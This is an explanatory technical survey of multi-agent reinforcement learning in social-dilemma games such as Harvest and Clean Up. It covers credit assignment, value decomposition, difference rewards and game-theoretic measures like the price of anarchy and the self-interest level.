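Agents trained on a common reward can still fail to coordinate. In the Clean Up game of *SocialJax*, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that starts cleaning alone leaves the total at zero. It is therefore still an equilibrium for no agent to clean, although every agent would receive more reward if three of them started together.

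One way to coordinate the agents is to have a single learner choose all their actions, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with eight actions each have $8^5$ = 32,768 combinations at every step.

### Why credit is harder to assign in a larger group

With a common reward, an agent that stands still while two teammates each eat an apple receives a reward of 2. Learning which agent's actions produced a reward is called multi-agent credit assignment. Agents also face temporal credit assignment, the problem of learning from actions whose effects are delayed.

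Suppose each agent's return varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, independently of the others. The variances add up, so

$$\text{Var}(U) = N\sigma^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SD}(U) = \sigma\sqrt{N}$$

The effect of one agent's act doesn't grow with $N$ in the same way. Suppose holding back raises the total by 10 apples and $\sigma$ is 20. We could detect the effect by comparing average totals from episodes with and without the act, and requiring the difference to be twice its standard error. This takes $8N\sigma^2/10^2 = 32N$ episodes of each kind, or 160 for five agents and 384 for twelve. Learning algorithms don't run this test, but their updates contain the same noise. Training on the average reward doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

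Agents' returns in harvesting games are not independent. A well-stocked map raises everyone's return at once, which makes the total noisier than the formula implies. Competition for the same apples makes the total less noisy, because an apple one agent takes is unavailable to the others.

An agent's own reward contains less of this noise, but in the five-harvester example it would teach the agent to strip.

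### Lazy agents and value decomposition

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "spurious" for rewards that come from teammates' unseen behaviour. It also describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another learns to do little.

They illustrate this with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice it needs. It gains nothing at its teammate's expense, because both receive the same reward, though it may look like a free-rider. If it learned to shoot well, both would receive more reward.

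Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate value for each agent. A Q-value estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Their method approximates the team's Q-value by a sum:

$$Q(h_1,\dots,h_N,\,a_1,\dots,a_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $a_i$ is its next action. Training compares the sum with the team's reward and passes the error back through the sum to every agent's network, so no agent needs its own reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $\tilde Q_i$. Since each term depends on only one agent's action, these separate choices also maximise the sum.

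Sunehag and colleagues tested the method in three two-player grid games, running each method ten times on each task. In Fetch, the team scores 3 points when a player picks up an object and 5 when the player delivers it. Both players receive every reward, but the learned values mostly separated the two players' contributions. For example, one player's value rose just before its own delivery.

In Checkers, one player earns the team 10 points per apple and loses it 10 per lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The second player should clear a path through the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate. It would have no reason to do this if it learned only from its own score.

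Value decomposition clearly beat both a single central learner and separate agents that learned directly from the team's reward. But in the hardest version of Fetch, where the players had to pass through one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared network weights. With shared weights and a label for each agent's role, the pair learned the task perfectly. These experiments had only two players, so they don't show how well the method works with the noise in large groups.

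A sum also can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two agents in Cleanup earn a total of 0 if neither cleans, 10 if one cleans and 4 if both do. If they try both actions equally often, the average total is 7 when a given agent cleans and 5 when it harvests. The best-fitting sum therefore gives cleaning the higher value for both agents. If they both follow it, they earn 4 instead of 10. (The mix of experience changes during training, so a real pair might still settle on one cleaner.)

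This may partly explain a result in *SocialJax*. Value decomposition agents cleared only about 14 river tiles in Clean Up, not many more than the 9 cleared by agents that learned from their own rewards. But in the open version of Harvest, they left about 21 apples on the map, close to the 24 left by common-reward agents. Guo and colleagues attribute the method's weaker results in harder games to the limits of adding the agents' individual values together. However, value decomposition also uses a different learning algorithm from the PPO agents in the comparison, which could explain some of the gap.

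### Difference rewards

Another solution is to reward each agent for the difference it makes to the total. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) gives the formula as

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $G$ is the group's reward, $z$ is what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$'s contribution. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default action instead of removing it. Since the second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ actually does, any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount.

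If stripping is the default for the five harvesters, an agent that restrains itself gets a difference reward of 10 and one that strips gets 0, regardless of how many others restrain themselves. The common reward ranges from 50 to 100 depending on how many agents restrain themselves. Chance variation in the others' returns cancels out of the difference reward as long as it is the same in both terms of the difference.

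Difference rewards depend on the choice of default, and they don't solve every coordination problem. If apples need three cleaners to grow, the first cleaner gets a difference reward of zero, because removing it doesn't change the total.

The second term is also hard to calculate, because it describes something that didn't happen. To calculate it, researchers need either the full reward function or a simulator they can reset and run again. A common alternative is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which trains a network called a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus a weighted average of the predictions for all its possible actions, where each weight is the probability that the agent would choose that action.

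Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared exact and learned methods of assigning credit to individual agents. Eight agents fight a simulated fire, and the simulator can replay any step with the same random events. To calculate an agent's difference reward, Moghaddasi replayed the step without the water or firebreak the agent had just placed. Over eight training runs per method, the burn score, a measure of how long the map burned, was 26.6 per cent with a shared reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. The score was lower with difference rewards in all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed.

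Training on credit from a COMA-style critic worked no better than training on the shared reward. Four trained critics explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Random events can change a fire's outcome far more than one agent's action does, so a critic can predict the outcome well and still be wrong about the action's effect.

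This method wouldn't transfer directly to Harvest, because Moghaddasi replayed only one step at a time for training. The harm from overharvesting comes later, so a one-step difference reward would be almost the same as an agent's own reward, and the dilemma would return. In Cleanup, agents would get no reward for clearing waste. Capturing these delayed effects would require much longer replays, and the results would vary more by chance.

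*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also assigns each agent credit based on how the joint outcome changes when that agent is removed. Its method needs only a few extra evaluations per prompt, whereas methods based on Shapley values evaluate many subsets of the team.

### Own reward against total reward in SocialJax

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents in nine games with independent PPO, once on individual rewards and once on the total. Harvest and Clean Up had seven agents each. The closed Harvest map has two rooms with one entrance each, and the partnership map has two entrances per room, so that it takes two agents to defend one. The table gives the average return, with the behaviour measure for each game:

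| Game | Return: own reward | Return: total | Behaviour: own reward | Behaviour: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 apples left | 23.7 apples left |
| Harvest, closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 apples left | 17.6 apples left |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 apples left | 17.8 apples left |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 9.3 tiles cleaned | 109.5 tiles cleaned |

Training on the common reward multiplied Harvest returns by about five or six. The apples left on the map suggest that the agents did this by conserving the stock. In Clean Up, agents that learned from their own rewards cleared a few tiles, but too few to earn anything.

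Training agents on the total also beat training them on individual reward in the other five games, but it didn't always give the best result. In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 when each kept part of its own reward and shared the rest, nearly twice as much as when they were trained on the total. Partial sharing also did better in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena (260 against 227), and slightly better in a mushroom-gathering game (415 against 398) and a mining game (741 against 726).

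The two groups in Clean Up cleared almost the same number of tiles, about 107 with partial sharing and 110 with the common reward, so less cleaning doesn't explain why the common-reward agents earned less. They may have cleaned at worse times or been worse at collecting the apples that grew. The second explanation fits the credit assignment problem, because an agent with a common reward gets 1 for an apple whether it or a teammate eats it. Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit easier to assign.

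The researchers also trained a version called MAPPO, in which a central network sees every agent's observations during training and estimates the value of the situation. It did well in Clean Up, where its agents cleared 134 tiles, but it was less stable. In the partnership version of Harvest, it did worse than independent agents with a common reward, so more information about teammates didn't reliably solve the problem.

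Wei and colleagues found similar limits with only two agents. They trained pairs on individual reward, on the team's average reward, and on a mixture that valued both the other agent's reward and equality. These are the collective returns per step:

| Training signal | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Team's average reward | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Mixture with equality | 0.31 | 0.72 |

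Cleaning was harder than usual in this Cleanup, because the cleaning beam failed half the time. In all ten runs with team reward, one agent did the cleaning while the other harvested. These pairs spent nearly as much time cleaning as the pairs with the mixed signal but earned 42 per cent less. Their returns were also less equal than with individual reward: 0.06 against 0.34, on a version of the equality score that runs from 0 to 1. (The Harvest figures come from a single random seed.)

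### When agents can't see who helped them

Agents can fail to learn a helpful act even if it doesn't lower their own reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026) describes a small grid game with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door. If both agents open their doors within 150 steps, each gets a further 1.

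The first agent must therefore drop the key after using it. The pair earns 0.5 in total if the first agent keeps the key, and 3 if it drops the key and the other agent uses it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether a teammate left it there. The researchers call such an act a hidden gift. Leaving an apple to regrow in Harvest is similar, because an agent that arrives later sees the apples but not who spared them.

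Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including COMA, MAPPO and value decomposition. They ran each with ten random seeds, for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some agents learned to open their own door and then keep the key. With value decomposition and three related methods, agents eventually stopped dropping the key and often failed to earn even the individual reward.

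These failures arise because the shared reward for dropping a key comes later, and only if the other agent finds the key and then its door. Early in training this seldom happens, so dropping the key usually brings no reward. An agent that drops the key too soon also loses its chance to open its own door. A conflict of interest can't explain the failures, since an agent loses nothing by dropping a key it has already used.

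The researchers then told each agent whether it held the key and whether its door was open, but this didn't help. Telling agents their own last action did help those that used a plain policy-gradient method, which directly makes well-rewarded actions more likely. These agents had a memory, so they could now connect an earlier key drop with a later reward. COMA, MAPPO and another method, QMIX, still failed with the same information.

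The successful agents' results varied widely, so Malenfant and Richards corrected the learning rule to account for the shared reward's dependence on a teammate whose policy is also changing. This made success much more consistent. The most stable form of the correction uses only the agent's own policy, but the researchers must know which part of the reward is individual and which is shared.

The game is deliberately simple, and the main tests used only two agents. Agents that could talk might agree to pass on the key, and a longer memory might make the connection easier to learn. The experiment is still good evidence that a shared reward is not enough for agents to learn to help one another, even when the helper loses nothing.

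### Common reward as a point of comparison

Researchers who propose a new way to get cooperation could compare it with common-reward training. Hughes and colleagues chose not to in 2018, for four reasons:

- it assumes away the question they wanted to study, which is how individuals come to act for the good of others;
- spurious rewards become a bigger problem as the number of agents increases;
- the collective reward may not be available in practice, for example because of privacy;
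- agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their particular partners.

The first reason is sound if the question is how cooperation emerges among self-interested agents, because an agent that receives the total has no self-interest to overcome. The result is still a useful comparison because it shows what agents can learn without the conflict. In the open version of Harvest, agents trained with the same algorithm earned 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the total, so the low score with individual rewards wasn't due to an inability to learn to harvest sustainably.

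The objection about scale is also reasonable, but it applies more in some games than in others. With seven agents, common-reward training worked well in Harvest and less well in Clean Up.

The privacy objection applies equally to Hughes and colleagues' method, because their inequity-averse agents observe a running total of every player's rewards. The objection is weaker for simulations, where researchers can add up the rewards during training and then let the agents act on their own observations.

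In Melting Pot, agents trained on group reward did badly with unfamiliar partners in a Stag Hunt, which gives some support to the concern that such agents depend on the partners they trained with. But agents trained on their own rewards in a fixed group also adapt to their partners, so this problem isn't unique to group reward.

Common reward is therefore a useful reference point, provided that researchers don't treat its score as the maximum. The maximum is at least as high as any total that agents reach, and it may be higher. In the Clean Up game of *SocialJax*, a new method that earned 1,200 would beat the common-reward score by 24 per cent but reach only about two thirds of the 1,780 that agents earned with partial sharing.

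## How can the gap between individual and collective interest be put into a number?

Game theorists have several ways to measure the gap between what benefits an agent and what benefits its group. The price of anarchy measures how much reward the group loses when its members follow their own interests. The selfishness level and the self-interest level measure the temptation to defect by how much each agent would have to share in the others' rewards before it cooperated.

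All three are easy to calculate for the five harvesters, who collect 100 apples in total if everyone holds back and 50 if everyone strips the trees.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{U_{\text{best}}}{U_{\text{worst equilibrium}}} = \frac{100}{50} = 2$$

The harvesters' only equilibrium is for everyone to strip, so self-interest costs the group half of what it could have had. (A companion measure, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. With only one equilibrium, it is also 2.)

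Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, point out that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the price of anarchy. If each harvester received 100 extra apples whatever it did, the ratio would drop to 600/550, or about 1.09. Yet an agent would still gain 6 apples by stripping, and the group would still lose 10.

The price of anarchy is also hard to interpret when the worst equilibrium's total is zero or negative. In the SocialJax version of Clean Up, nobody cleans in the worst equilibrium, so the total is zero and the price of anarchy is infinite, however small the best possible harvest. In games with fines, the worst total can be negative, and the ratio then has no useful meaning.

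### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer measure the temptation to act selfishly. They add a share $\alpha$ of the group's total $U$ to each agent's own payoff $R_i$, giving $R_i + \alpha U$, and look for the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the group's best outcome an equilibrium.

If four harvesters hold back, the fifth gets $20 + 100\alpha$ if it holds back too and $26 + 90\alpha$ if it strips. Holding back is at least as good when $10\alpha \geq 6$, so the selfishness level is 0.6. This is the agent's gain from stripping divided by the group's loss, a ratio that Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor. If a game has several tempting deviations from the best outcome, the selfishness level is the largest of their appeal factors.

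A share of 0.6 for each of five agents would hand out three times what the group earned, on top of the original payoffs. But dividing all payoffs by the same number doesn't change anyone's choice. If we divide by 4, each agent gets

$$\frac{R_i + 0.6\,U}{4} = 0.25\,R_i + 0.15\,U$$

and the five payments add up to exactly $U$. The same incentive can therefore come from redistributing the apples the group already has.

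### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, start from redistribution. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

At $s = 1$ each agent keeps all of its own reward, and at $s = 1/N$ every agent receives the group's average reward, as in common-reward training. The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice.

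For the harvesters, stripping raises an agent's own return by 6 and lowers the other four returns by 4 each. Its payoff after the exchange changes by

$$6s - \frac{1-s}{4}\times 16 = 10s - 4$$

This is negative when $s$ is below 0.4, and an agent is indifferent at exactly 0.4, so the self-interest level is 0.4. At that level, each harvester would have to give away 60 per cent of its apples, 15 per cent to each companion.

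These are the same proportions as in the rescaled version of the selfishness level, where an agent gets 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 of its own return and 0.15 of everyone else's. In both schemes, another agent's apple counts for 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 as much as the agent's own. The relative weight can be calculated from either measure:

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{1-s}{(N-1)\,s}$$

The exchange need not leave anyone with fewer apples. If all five agents hold back, each earns 20 apples, gives away 12 and receives 12. But the exchange requires that the agents can make a binding agreement before the game and that an apple is worth the same to all of them.

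### When the two measures disagree

The selfishness level only requires that nobody gains by leaving the best outcome. The self-interest level requires cooperation to be dominant, so that it pays whatever the others do. For the harvesters the difference doesn't matter, because stripping has the same effects however many others strip. It does matter in the Stag Hunt. The table uses the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues gave for the three classic two-player games, and counts only equilibria in which players don't randomise:

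| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chicken | 1.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Five harvesters | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so the game's selfishness level is zero. Players would still have to give away a third of their rewards to remove the fear motive.

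Group size also affects the measures differently. Suppose there are twelve harvesters instead of five, and stripping still gains an agent 6 and costs each of the others 4. The selfishness level falls from 0.6 to about 0.16, because the group now loses 38 apples each time an agent strips. The self-interest level stays at 0.4, because each agent still has to give away 60 per cent of its reward, now split among eleven others.

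Neither measure always makes large groups look more cooperative. In a public goods game where an organiser doubles all contributions and divides them equally, the selfishness level under Apt and Schäfer's formula rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each player gets back a smaller share of its own contribution.

Equal sharing can also make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and one particular neighbour gains 3. Under equal exchange, players can keep 60 per cent of their rewards. They can keep 75 per cent if each shares only with the player whose choice affects its reward. Targeted sharing wouldn't help the five harvesters, because one harvester's stripping hurts the other four equally.

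### A large loss with a weak temptation

A group can lose nearly everything in a game where the temptation is tiny. Here are two invented games for two harvesters:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 100 each | 100 each |
| One strips | 101 for it, 0 for the other | 190 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both strip | 1 each | 90 each |
| Price of anarchy | 100 | 1.11 |
| Selfishness level | 0.01 | 9 |
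| Self-interest level | 0.99 | 0.53 |

Stripping is the dominant strategy in both games. In Game A it cuts the pair's total from 200 apples to 2, but an agent gains only one apple by stripping, and the pair could prevent the collapse by agreeing to share just over 1 per cent of their rewards. In Game B the total falls by only a tenth, but the agents would have to share almost half of their rewards to prevent that loss. Apt and Schäfer prove that any finite temptation above zero can occur with any loss, by constructing a two-player game for each combination.

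The selfishness level can also exaggerate a problem. In Apt and Schäfer's model of a commons, each agent chooses what fraction of a resource to take, and the value of each unit falls as the total taken rises. The total payoff is highest when the agents together take half the resource. Suppose two agents take a quarter each, and one raises its take to 0.26. It gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, so the appeal factor, the ratio of gain to loss, is 24. If it takes only 0.251, the appeal factor is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so the selfishness level is infinite.

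This result means only that no finite share makes the agents stop at exactly half of the resource. With $\alpha = 1$, the model has an equilibrium in which the two agents take about 57 per cent of the resource and earn 98 per cent of the best total. Harvesting rates in a real game are also a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how much sharing gets the group close to its best total.

### A selfishness level for games with many states

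Harvest and Cleanup have no small payoff table from which to calculate a selfishness level. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) take what they call a first step towards calculating one for such games, limited to two players. They consider critical states, from which a choice between a cooperating and a defecting policy has the payoffs of a social dilemma. They calculate a selfishness level for each critical state and use the largest as the level of the whole game.

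Taking the largest value across all states is cautious, as the researchers acknowledge. A single state in which one agent can badly exploit another sets the level for the whole game, even if agents hardly ever reach that state.

Their formula for a state with a gain from exploitation, in the notation of the Schelling diagrams, is

$$\alpha = \frac{D(1) - C(1)}{2C(1) - D(1)}$$

The denominator should be the group's loss when one agent defects, but it leaves out $C(0)$, the return of the exploited cooperator. The formula is correct only if that return is zero. For the Chicken payoffs above, the formula gives 0.5 instead of 1. Subtracting $C(0)$ from every payoff first would fix this, because shifting all payoffs by a constant doesn't change the selfishness level.

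Roesch and colleagues also trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest, adding a share of the total reward to each agent's own. They found the measure too complex to calculate for these games, so they set $\alpha$ by hand. A value of 100 noticeably improved the total in both games. At that value, another agent's apple counts for 99 per cent as much as the agent's own, so the experiment is nearly the same as common-reward training and doesn't show how little sharing would have been enough.

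### Estimating the self-interest level by training

A year later, the four researchers who had defined the self-interest level estimated it for larger groups. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes the method:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent has its own network and learns from its own reward.
2. Introduce reward exchange and keep training the same agents while lowering $s$ in nine steps. At the first step, an agent's own reward counts 20 times as much as another agent's. At the last, they count equally.
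3. Find the value of $s$ with the highest average total. The estimate is the largest $s$ whose total is not significantly lower.

Training starts from selfish policies to make the test demanding. If agents that have learned to overharvest switch to restraint at some value of $s$, then at that value an agent probably gets more reward from cooperating than from defecting, even while the others still defect.

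The researchers applied the method to three Melting Pot games: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents did well without any exchange, but the stock collapsed with five or more. The table shows the total reward for values of $s$ near the threshold, as averages over five training runs with standard deviations in brackets:

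| Fraction kept ($s$) | Weight on another's reward | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

The estimated self-interest level is at least 0.29 but below 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 for Clean Up. The lowest possible value for seven agents is 1/7, or about 0.14. So agents in both games can keep roughly twice as much as under a common reward, but still have to give away around 70 per cent of their reward.

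Sharing also changed who did the cleaning in Clean Up. In a recording made before the exchange, three agents cleaned at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. In a recording made afterwards, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples itself. Its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

There is no estimate of this gap for the game Externality Mushrooms. In that game, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, green ones reward all agents equally, and blue ones reward every agent except the eater. Exchanging rewards didn't raise the group's total reward. A Schelling diagram showed that the total was already highest when one agent in the group defected, so the game didn't meet the researchers' definition of a dilemma.

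### How precise are the estimates?

The ranges show only the gaps between the values of $s$ that the researchers tried. They aren't confidence intervals.

The estimate for Commons Harvest is fairly convincing, because the total reward nearly doubled between $s = 0.33$ and $s = 0.29$ and then levelled off. The estimate for Clean Up is less certain. At $s = 0.29$ the total was already 90 per cent of the best, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06, which the researchers counted as significant because their cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest, so there is little evidence that the temptation is stronger in one game than in the other.

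More runs would help, but they take a lot of computation. Each stage took 18 million steps. A seven-player game has seven stages to build up the group and nine more for the levels of exchange, so five runs need about 1.4 billion steps. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of the much simpler game Coins takes about 150 hours on Melting Pot with one popular training library, and less than three hours on SocialJax.

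They also tried four levels of exchange in SocialJax, though they leave formal estimates of the self-interest level to later work. They looked for the smallest weight on another agent's reward that gave at least 95 per cent of the best total. In Clean Up it was 0.5, in line with the Melting Pot estimate. In the open version of Harvest, agents needed the full common reward, whereas a weight of 0.4 was enough in Melting Pot. In SocialJax, a weight of 0.5 gave a total of only 283, compared with 420 for the common reward. The regrowth rules and the training both differ from those in Melting Pot, and either could explain the different Harvest results.

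The result also depends on the standard of comparison. In SocialJax's Clean Up, a weight of 0.25 gave a total of 1,260, which is more than the 970 from common-reward training but well below the best result, 1,780. An agent can therefore keep 40 per cent of its reward if the standard is common-reward training, but only 25 per cent if it is the best result.

### Temptation or failure to learn?

If a group still defects at some value of $s$, its agents may get more reward by defecting, or they may get more by cooperating but not have discovered this yet. The total reward looks the same in both cases.

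Externality Mushrooms shows that this is a practical problem. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when others eat the new green mushrooms. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, this makes green the better choice even for a selfish agent. Yet agents that began training in the full group ate almost only red ones. Agents learned the value of green mushrooms only if they started in small groups, where each agent's share of the reward was larger.

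Poor learning can be mistaken for a temptation to defect when only agents trained in the full group are observed. In the SocialJax mushroom game, exchange raised the total reward from 232 to 415. That increase would normally suggest a conflict of interest, but exchange may partly have made up for poor learning.

The estimated self-interest level is too low if training misses cooperation that was possible, and too high if agents are too clumsy to find a profitable way to defect. Starting from selfish policies reduces the risk of the second error but makes the result depend on the starting point. When training was restarted from agents that had only played alone, groups reached cooperation at a value of $s$ slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

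The highest total reached in training isn't the true maximum either. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more apples than all seven did together at any level of exchange. With rewards split equally, all seven would have gained if six had stood in a corner and let one harvest. The estimate therefore marks the point where more sharing stops helping this learning algorithm, which may not be the point where the best collective outcome becomes each agent's best choice.

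A Schelling diagram provides a partial check. In the researchers' diagram for Commons Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting however many others cooperated, and each extra cooperator raised the total. Agents in that game therefore have an incentive to defect, at least for the two policies compared. The self-interest level for those policies can be calculated from the diagram's returns without further training, by finding the threshold for each number of cooperators and taking the lowest, as with the five harvesters.
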